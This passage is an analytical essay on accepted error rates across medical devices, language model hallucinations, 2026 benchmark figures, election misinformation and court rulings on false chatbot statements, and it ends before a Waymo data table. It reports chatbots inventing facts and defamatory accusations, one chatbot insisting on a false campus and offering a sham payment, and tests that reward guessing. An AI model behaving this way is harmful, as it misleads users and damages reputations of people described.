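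Suppose an implant causes a serious allergic reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, and surgeons fit 20,000 a year. The manufacturer expects 20 reactions a year, and on a typical statistical test with a 5 percent limit on false alarms, it would need to see at least 29 before calling the increase significant. If the true rate rose by a quarter, to an average of 25 reactions, the chance of reaching 29 in a year would be only about 1 in 4. For a device with 2 million new users a year and 2,000 expected reactions, the test would almost certainly detect the same percentage increase. Trend reporting therefore suits very widely used products, as long as someone counts the injuries reliably.

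Trend reporting also misses rates that are high but steady. If the manufacturer foresaw 20 reactions and gets 20 every year, it never has to file a trend report, even if a competitor's implant causes only 5. Somebody else has to judge whether the original figure was low enough. For riskier devices in the EU, the first to judge are notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices before sale.

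### The reports that stayed out of the public database

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, which puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. In 1997 the FDA began letting some of them send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead, under a scheme called Alternative Summary Reporting. Deaths and unusual events still needed individual reports. This spared FDA staff from reading thousands of nearly identical forms, but the summaries didn't go into MAUDE.

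Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) revealed in March 2019 that manufacturers had sent reports of at least 1.1 million incidents to the unpublished files since 2016. For surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the unpublished files received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. Surgeons who checked MAUDE, the public database, could therefore see less than 1 percent of that year's stapler reports.

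In a letter to doctors that month, the FDA counted about 41,000 individual stapler reports since 2011. By the end of May, its total was nearly 110,000, including the summaries and several more months of reports. Anyone who relied on the public database would have badly underestimated how often staplers failed. The counts don't show how dangerous staplers were, though, because they don't include the number of operations.

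The FDA ended the scheme in June 2019 and published its records, which covered 5.7 million incidents over two decades. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class. A programme that the FDA started in 2018 still accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries, and those summaries go into the public MAUDE database. The FDA could therefore have avoided most of the paperwork without withholding the figures from surgeons.

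### When separate treatment is defensible

The case for separate treatment is strongest when an injury's rate is public, its cause is understood and its victims are compensated. The oral polio vaccine met these conditions once the compensation programme began in 1988. Even then, accepting eight paralysed people a year was only as justified as the decision not to switch vaccines, which became harder to defend once a stronger killed-virus vaccine was available. An accepted injury rate should therefore be reviewed by a set date, preferably by someone who doesn't sell the product.

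The device rules do less than the vaccine rules for people who are hurt. A patient with an expected side-effect may get neither an individual report nor any compensation, because the EU's reporting rules don't create a fund like the one for American vaccines. But a manufacturer that wants to stop reporting each case has to commit in writing to an expected rate, which regulators can hold it to. The American summary scheme asked manufacturers to show that a problem was well known, which is a much weaker requirement because a well-known problem can still be getting worse.

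Summaries can also hide a new cause of a familiar injury. A stapler that jams because of a faulty batch of parts may look the same in a spreadsheet as one that jams for the usual reason. An individual report can include the surgeon's account, which may be the only sign that the two failures are different. A regulator that accepts summaries can reduce this danger by asking for the full details of a random sample of cases.

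## Chatbot hallucination and where its error rate comes from

A medical device manufacturer usually learns how common a side effect is by counting the patients who have had it. The developer of a language model can predict some failures before anyone uses the product, because the way a model learns makes it especially likely to get certain kinds of question wrong. In one example, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It hallucinated a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

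*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why such errors occur. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the company can hardly claim that hallucinations are unexpected.

### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. In the second stage, called post-training, they train it to answer questions helpfully and make fewer false statements.

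Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if every document in its training data were true. Their argument compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes only true statements must in effect reject all the plausible false ones. The bound for a base model is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

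The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones. V is the number of plausible valid statements, and E is the number of plausible false ones. The model "accepts" a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/E. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text.

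Suppose the model's training data contains nothing about a person's birthday, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. Its only error is rejecting the true date, but true statements make up half the test, so it misclassifies 50 percent. The bound is 2 × 50 percent minus 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which matches how often a model that picks a date at random is wrong.

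In this example δ is zero. Pretraining generally keeps δ small, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low can improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. A base model could avoid errors on unknowable facts only by matching its training text badly, which pretraining penalizes.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues base the bound on the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong.

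The reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. A singleton rate of 20 percent suggests that about one new question in five will concern someone whose birthday the model never saw. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which shrink as the training data grow. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 percent. The theorem assumes that future questions resemble the training questions and that nothing else reveals the answer.

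A developer can therefore foresee both that some answers will be wrong and which subjects will produce errors. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training data mention them often, but they are likely to get a date wrong if it appears only in a single obituary.

Hallucinations also have causes other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models process text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. A later DeepSeek model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also invent references to books and articles, including the false citations that have reached courts, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

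### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers compare models on standard tests, most of which count only correct answers. On such a test, a model that guesses a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains gets none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

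They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80 percent confident should answer, because it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 70 percent confident should abstain, because it would lose an average of 0.2 points by answering.

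The penalty reflects how bad a wrong answer is relative to how good a right one is. If a wrong medicine dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 99 percent. For a pub quiz, it could be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate the ideal penalty for every use, so they want tests to state one openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

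### One model with two error rates

Whether a model guesses or abstains when unsure can greatly change its error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with GPT-5-mini, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to guess when unsure.

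| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 comparison | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, 2025 comparison | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain questions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the 2025 comparison, o4-mini answered 51 more questions in every hundred than the other model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It would still rank higher on a leaderboard that counted only correct answers. Some of the difference might come from the models themselves. That can't explain the later result for GPT-5-mini, because only the instruction changed. The model gave nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

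A developer can also lower the error rate by adding a check. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per hundred questions, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42. In the Hand formula, the burden is the seven right answers lost per hundred questions, plus the computing cost of a second answer and a comparison. Ignoring computing cost, the check is worth having if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

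Training can also set the balance between answering and abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with different rewards for saying "I don't know". It found that moderate rewards could cut wrong answers significantly without badly reducing performance, especially in larger models.

The developer has only partial control, though. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models that a wrong answer would lose them 3 or 9 points, the models abstained more often, but without the extra check they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

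### Whether hallucination is avoidable

OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that has a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, so their bound for base models doesn't show that a finished product must hallucinate. A developer defending hallucinations as "unavoidable", on the reasoning that comment k applies to the rabies vaccine, would have to explain why its model couldn't have declined to answer.

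The developer could reply that such a model would be much less useful. Justice Sotomayor's test for vaccines included the same question, whether a safer design would compromise the product's usefulness. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found two small models that each answered 38.8 percent of questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30 percent of the questions and Gemma-2-9B on 58.67 percent, because Llama abstained much more. In that comparison, more abstention did not mean fewer correct answers. But GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67 percent of the questions, which would frustrate most users. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models tell users where to find reliable information when they abstain.

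A search engine can supply facts the model lacks, which reduces hallucinations without requiring the model to abstain. But it doesn't change the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Rates for the models of 2026

Published rates are hard to compare because developers and testers count errors over different denominators. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the company changed the figures to 2 and 9.4 percent within hours, then changed them back. OpenAI said that most test results vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. A change of about two points hardly matters for a score near 100 percent, but it roughly halved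 Astra's reported hallucination rate.

The figures come from an internal OpenAI test. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical report on the model doesn't give the number of test items. If the true rate were 4.2 percent, random variation alone could produce a measured rate anywhere from about 2.4 to 6 percent on a test with 500 items. With 10,000 items, the range would be about 3.8 to 4.6 percent.

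An independent test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in autumn 2026, at 4 percent. This means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it nearly always abstained or gave a partial answer, not that 4 percent of all its answers were wrong.

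The test also reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68 percent, but its net score was 46, so it got about 22 percent of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, as the test defines it, was about 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which works out to about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Claude is the better choice only for someone who can check the answers.

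Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The 2026 version is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy, so comparing scores across the two versions understates their progress.

Anthropic's own tests also use difficult questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1 percent of one such set correctly and was unsure about 12.9 percent. It answered the rest, about 27 percent of all the questions, incorrectly.

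The error rate for longer answers depends on whether testers count claims or whole responses. In a 2025 test on real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, OpenAI found that 12.7 percent of its o3 model's claims were wrong, but 22 percent of responses contained at least one major error. For the later GPT-5.2 Thinking, AIgazine reports error rates of 0.8 percent per claim and 5.8 percent per response. A company could truthfully advertise either rate, but a user who relies on the whole response needs the per-response rate.

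### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi entered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google and checked the summaries. Of the summaries Oumi could assess, about 91 percent answered correctly in February 2026, up from 85 percent in October 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*.

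News reports estimated the number of wrong answers by multiplying the remaining 9 percent by Google's 5 trillion searches a year. The Times, quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, estimated tens of millions an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives about 225 billion a year. But 9 percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so Chandler's figure makes sense only if about half of all searches produce a summary.

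Both estimates also depend on people asking Google questions as hard as SimpleQA's. Google objected that the questions don't resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Google's models get similar scores, within about 3 percentage points, on a version of SimpleQA that Google had checked. That addresses the wrong reference answers, but not the difference between test questions and real searches. A search for a shop's opening hours may be easier than a SimpleQA question, or harder if the hours have just changed.

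Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, used one of its own to detect hallucinations and also checked whether the linked sources supported the summaries. It found that 39 percent of the summaries were both correct and fully supported. Among the correct ones, the share that readers couldn't fully verify from the links rose from 37 to 56 percent between the two tests, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Readers who check a summary's sources may therefore find nothing that confirms or corrects it.

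### Seven chatbots on how to vote

A test of election questions came closer to measuring harm. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reported on a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and two Google search features (*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what voters ask.

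In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit that ran the test said it had found similar results on Claude's website.

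Outdated answers don't fit the theory of rare facts very well, because an old registration deadline may appear in the training data hundreds of times and still be wrong this year. Developers can foresee this kind of error even more easily, because they know when elections take place and that the rules change between them.

Other studies used different definitions and found higher rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain no false statement, so it wouldn't necessarily count as a hallucination, but it could still leave a voter at the polling station without the right identification.

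The nonprofit separately counted answers that could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. These made up 5.9 percent of all answers, and about two in five of the wrong or outdated ones. Even this figure doesn't measure harm, because some voters would check the information elsewhere and others had already registered. Estimating the harm would require knowing how many people acted on a wrong answer and lost their chance to vote.

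Abstention doesn't remove this risk, because a voter who gets no answer isn't misled about a deadline but may still miss it. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish, 32 percent of responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent in English.

The harm also depends on whether errors are independent. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. If a chatbot repeats such an error to everyone who asks, the effects are concentrated in one district in one week, but they would barely change the average error rate for the whole country over a year.

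## Court rulings on false chatbot statements

Developers can predict that their models will make some false statements. Since 2025, courts in Georgia, Hangzhou, Munich and Delaware have considered whether a company is liable for a particular false statement. Two ruled for the company, one ruled against it and one let the case continue. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of harm, so they disagree less than these results suggest.

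### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl, an American journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. ChatGPT's answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the group, had been accused of embezzling its money. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced made-up information and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. He concluded within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation, the tort of harming someone's reputation with a false statement.

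A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit in May 2025, before the case reached a jury. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes much of the court's reasoning in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that treating this as negligence "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because OpenAI could then operate a language model only if it paid for every mistake, however much care it took.

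By the same reasoning, Agatha, Simons's careful tunnel builder, is not at fault. But the court did not rule that ChatGPT's error rate was reasonable. Walters had to show what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he offered no evidence of it. A better-prepared plaintiff could name a precaution, such as the double-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested, and the court would then have to weigh the burden of that precaution against the harm it prevents.

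Walters also lost on every other point. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters didn't rebut this. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he couldn't seek punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

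Goldman thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance. He also sees a problem with judging care by industry standards, because OpenAI is large enough to set them and will probably always meet them, while smaller developers may struggle to do so.

### The Hangzhou chatbot and the missing campus

In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that didn't exist, kept repeating the claim when he objected, and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong. When Liang showed it the university's admissions page, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

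The court dismissed Liang's claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). It held that the chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan didn't bind the company because software has no legal capacity to make a promise, the company hadn't used the chatbot to make offers, and Liang couldn't reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

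Liang also argued that the false information had misled him. The court judged this claim under ordinary negligence instead of strict product liability, because it regarded the chatbot as a service. A Chinese newspaper report, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), lists four reasons for this choice. A general chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. Its information isn't usually very dangerous. The provider can't sufficiently foresee or control what the chatbot generates. Finally, strict liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

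The argument about foresight is right that the provider couldn't foresee this particular invented campus. But the provider could know how often its chatbot makes errors, and it could make the chatbot decline to answer more often.

The court did set out what a careful provider must do:

- It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a specific warning at the right moment when something important is at stake.
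- It must use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy, such as looking up documents before answering.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the 浙江法治报 report that the duty to prevent illegal content concerns results, so a provider is at fault as soon as such content appears. For ordinary accuracy, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort. The court found no fault because the company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and its chatbot looked up documents.

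Liang also couldn't prove that he had missed a chance to apply or that the false answer had affected his decision. Neither side appealed. The court expects more of chatbots that deal with health or emotional support, but CTILS notes that the court didn't have to decide what a provider owes when a hallucination contributes to a death or mental illness.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to a search for the German publisher Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher with companies accused of luring people into unwanted subscriptions. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher.

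The publisher and a subsidiary complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days later still produced a similar text.

On May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Until then, German courts had generally held search engines responsible for unlawful content only after someone reported an obvious violation. A search engine can't check every page it lists, and people couldn't find their way around the internet without one. The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

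- The overview answered the question in its own words and arranged the answer in its own way.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- Google controls the system and can compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors.
- People can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews.
- The owners of the linked pages never made the false claims, so victims can't sue them. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, many victims would have no remedy at all.

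The judges concluded that the overview was Google's own statement. According to the official German text, published as LG München I (2026), an order of this kind doesn't depend on fault, so it made no difference how careful Google had been or what it knew about its error rate. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check a statement might begin only when someone complains, but they didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice.

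Google also argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German law already protects people from false headlines on the assumption that some readers look only at the front page. The overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

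The ruling is a preliminary injunction, issued without a full trial and based partly on an affidavit, and it awards no damages. The judges rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, which the judges didn't consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The other concerned wording that appeared in neither overview. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

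Other German courts have been moving in a similar direction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* mentions rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different areas of law. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may address the question before the Munich dispute ends.

A court in Aachen has since issued a similar injunction over Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers. Pfitzer (2026) describes in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* how AI Mode confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed that man's criminal conviction to him. The doctor found out only because a colleague told him. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act.

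### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, says he first complained to Google in December 2023, after its Bard chatbot falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee who corresponded with him told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawsuit concerns 22 later statements by Google's AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't argue any of them are true. Starbuck is seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Google has said his complaints mostly concern Bard hallucinations that it dealt with in 2023.

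In July 2026 Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Google also accepted, for this motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore doesn't settle that question or show that Google did anything wrong.

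Google relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users. Adams replied that the Georgia court had decided *Walters* after both sides gathered evidence, which showed what warnings the reader had seen. She had no such evidence about Google's warnings. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory.

Starbuck alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 people and that Google deliberately designed its AI to damage people like him. His evidence for both claims is weak because it comes from Google's AI itself, which could have made them up, as it allegedly made up a criminal record for him. Adams allowed the allegations for now because she couldn't rule them out without evidence.

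His letters to Google's legal department are more important. He wrote them on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements date from August 14 or later. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible people at Google ignored them, that could help prove actual malice. But the letters aren't yet in evidence, and Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing proof of what those people knew.

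### Where the courts disagree

| | Walters | Hangzhou | Munich | Starbuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who claims to be harmed | Person described | User | Companies described | Person described |
| What they want | Damages | Damages | Injunction | Damages |
| Must they prove fault? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Complaint before the lawsuit | No retraction request | In the chat | Letter and online form | Posts and letters, he says |
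| Result so far | Claim failed | Claim failed | Mostly granted | Continues |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different remedies the plaintiffs sought. The Munich publishers wanted Google to stop repeating specific claims, and German courts can order this without finding fault. To get compensation under general German negligence law, the publishers would have had to show that Google was at fault. The Munich and Georgia courts could therefore agree that releasing a system with a known error rate isn't automatically negligent.

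An injunction is also a smaller burden on a provider than liability for every error. It applies to particular statements about particular people, and Google can keep offering AI Overviews. Complying may still be difficult, because a model that has stopped producing a sentence may produce it again. Google told the Munich court that its system had already changed and no longer displayed the disputed texts. A later overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges issued the injunction anyway because they couldn't rule out a recurrence. If a million people made the same search and the false claim returned once in 100,000 times, Google would repeat it ten times. Google could avoid this by switching off overviews for that search. German courts also fine a company for violating an injunction only if it was at fault.

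The courts disagree about control. The Hangzhou court thought that providers have too little control over their chatbots' answers to be held strictly liable, while the Munich judges thought that Google could check its overviews against the sources. This is partly because the products differ: an overview summarises a few web pages, while a general chatbot may answer without consulting any. But the Hangzhou company's chatbot also looked up documents, so the company might have been able to check whether the university had such a campus.

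A complaint gives the provider what Simons calls individualised knowledge, because it identifies the victim and the false statement. Under almost any of these laws, continuing to publish the statement is then much harder to defend. Walters never asked for a retraction, whereas the Munich publishers complained and kept finding false statements, as did Starbuck by his account.

However, a duty that begins with a complaint leaves victims to discover the problem themselves. Chatbot answers are usually private, and someone who loses a job offer because of one may never learn why. A complaint may also go unread by the company, as perhaps happened in the Hangzhou case, where Liang complained to the chatbot.

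### The warning defence

A warning can help users protect themselves from a chatbot's mistakes, but it doesn't protect other people whom the chatbot defames. Liang could read that the chatbot made mistakes and check the university's website before applying. Walters didn't use ChatGPT to ask about himself, and a warning to Riehl gave Walters no way to protect his reputation.

The best argument for the defence is that a warning can indirectly protect the person accused, because an accusation does little damage if readers don't believe it. This argument fits *Walters*, where the only reader was an insider with good reasons to be suspicious. According to the media law blog Inforrm, the same claim might also fail in England, where the law requires serious harm to reputation.

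A warning is a weaker defense when many people read the statement. If 10,000 people see a false accusation and a warning persuades nine in ten to disregard it, 1,000 still believe it. The warning has reduced the harm, which is a reason to lower compensation but hardly to deny it altogether.

A general warning also does little to help readers decide which answers to doubt. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 answer in 100 wrong and displays the same warning under every answer. A reader who takes the warning seriously and knows nothing else should still be about 99 percent confident in each answer. The reader should be more sceptical of a surprising accusation, but most people don't know enough about a stranger to tell whether an accusation is surprising.

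The defence therefore becomes weaker as models improve. A court can plausibly hold that nobody should believe a system that is wrong half the time, but it can't plausibly say the same of a system that is right 99% of the time. Inforrm similarly argues that users will increasingly treat AI answers as fact, whatever the disclaimers say. A developer that advertises a low error rate gives them another reason to do so.

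A warning that the model had found no source for a specific accusation would be more useful, because readers could doubt that answer without doubting the rest. The model could also leave the accusation out. The Munich overview did neither, and its text gave no sign of uncertainty, although users could open a box with information about its sources.

Warnings can also affect whether a court finds fault. The Hangzhou court treated clear notices as part of a provider's duty of care, and the Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings as evidence against actual malice. Giving warnings this weight is reasonable when the provider knows only about errors in general. Once someone has reported a specific false statement, a notice that the system "can make mistakes" doesn't justify leaving that statement in place. Goldman warns that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits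 of this kind are pointless. Companies could then use disclaimers to defeat claims by people who never saw them.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The Hangzhou court treated a chatbot as a service, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software placed on the market from December 9, 2026 as a product. The directive, which member states must write into their national laws, covers AI systems whether people install them or use them online, so a company can't avoid liability by calling its chatbot an online service. The company also can't exclude this liability in its user agreement.

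The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Only individuals and those acting on their behalf can claim. The directive doesn't cover financial loss alone, and it doesn't list damage to reputation as a harm. Companies like the Munich publishers therefore couldn't use it, and neither could Liang for a missed university application. Starbuck's distress would count only if it amounted to a medically recognised condition. Defamation law will remain the main remedy for false accusations by chatbots.

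The directive is more relevant to a user who takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice. But its preamble states that information is not a product and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the previous directive in 2021, when it held that bad advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had recommended a horseradish treatment for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her ankle.

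The directive therefore does not cover an e-book that states the wrong dose, but it does cover software that makes an infusion pump deliver the wrong dose. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that tells a user to take the wrong dose. The provider can argue that the user acted on information, just like the newspaper reader. The user can answer that the newspaper only carried advice written by a person, whereas the chatbot's software produced the false sentence while doing what people use it for. The user's argument seems stronger, because chatbots mostly generate text, and if the directive covered none of that text, including AI systems in it would do little for chatbot users. But courts have yet to decide, and they may treat a dosing tool differently from a general chatbot.

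### Whether an error rate can be a defect

Courts applying the directive decide what safety people are entitled to expect by considering legal safety requirements, how the maker presents the product, how people can foreseeably use it, whether it continues to learn after sale, and the needs of its intended users. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the most accurate chatbot on the market doesn't automatically set the standard for the others.

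In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that any pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. Patients depend on these devices to stay alive, so they are entitled to expect very few failures. The same reasoning could apply to a language model that gives medical advice if its error rate were far above what patients can reasonably expect.

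Publishing the rate wouldn't necessarily prevent this. According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect. Suppose most hospital dosing software recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 calculations, but one company's does so once in 1,000, and the company discloses this. The disclosure would help hospitals choose a different product, but a patient who received the wrong dose could still argue that the software was defective. A clear statement that a general chatbot is unsuitable for medical questions might lower what users can expect of it, but the statement would count for less if the company knew that many people asked such questions anyway.

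Keeping the rate secret is risky too. If an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Unpublished test results could therefore reach the court.

A court could also read the directive as allowing it to focus on the single harmful answer and disregard the rate. The directive presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the damage. If a wildly wrong dose counts as an obvious malfunction, the overall rate would matter as little as it does for exploding soda bottles. The chatbot company that expects to harm a hundred people a day would then generally have to compensate all of them for injuries the directive covers. If courts instead ask whether the overall rate is low enough, which the wording also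 permits, the company might owe nothing.

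## Driverless cars and the comparison with human drivers

A court can't decide whether a chatbot's error rate is low enough without something to compare it with. For driverless cars, the obvious comparison is human drivers, because they use the same streets and police record many of their crashes. Aviation regulators set an absolute limit on catastrophic failures, but a robotaxi company usually defends its accepted failure rate by showing that human drivers do worse. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the most public data.

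### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles, alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places:

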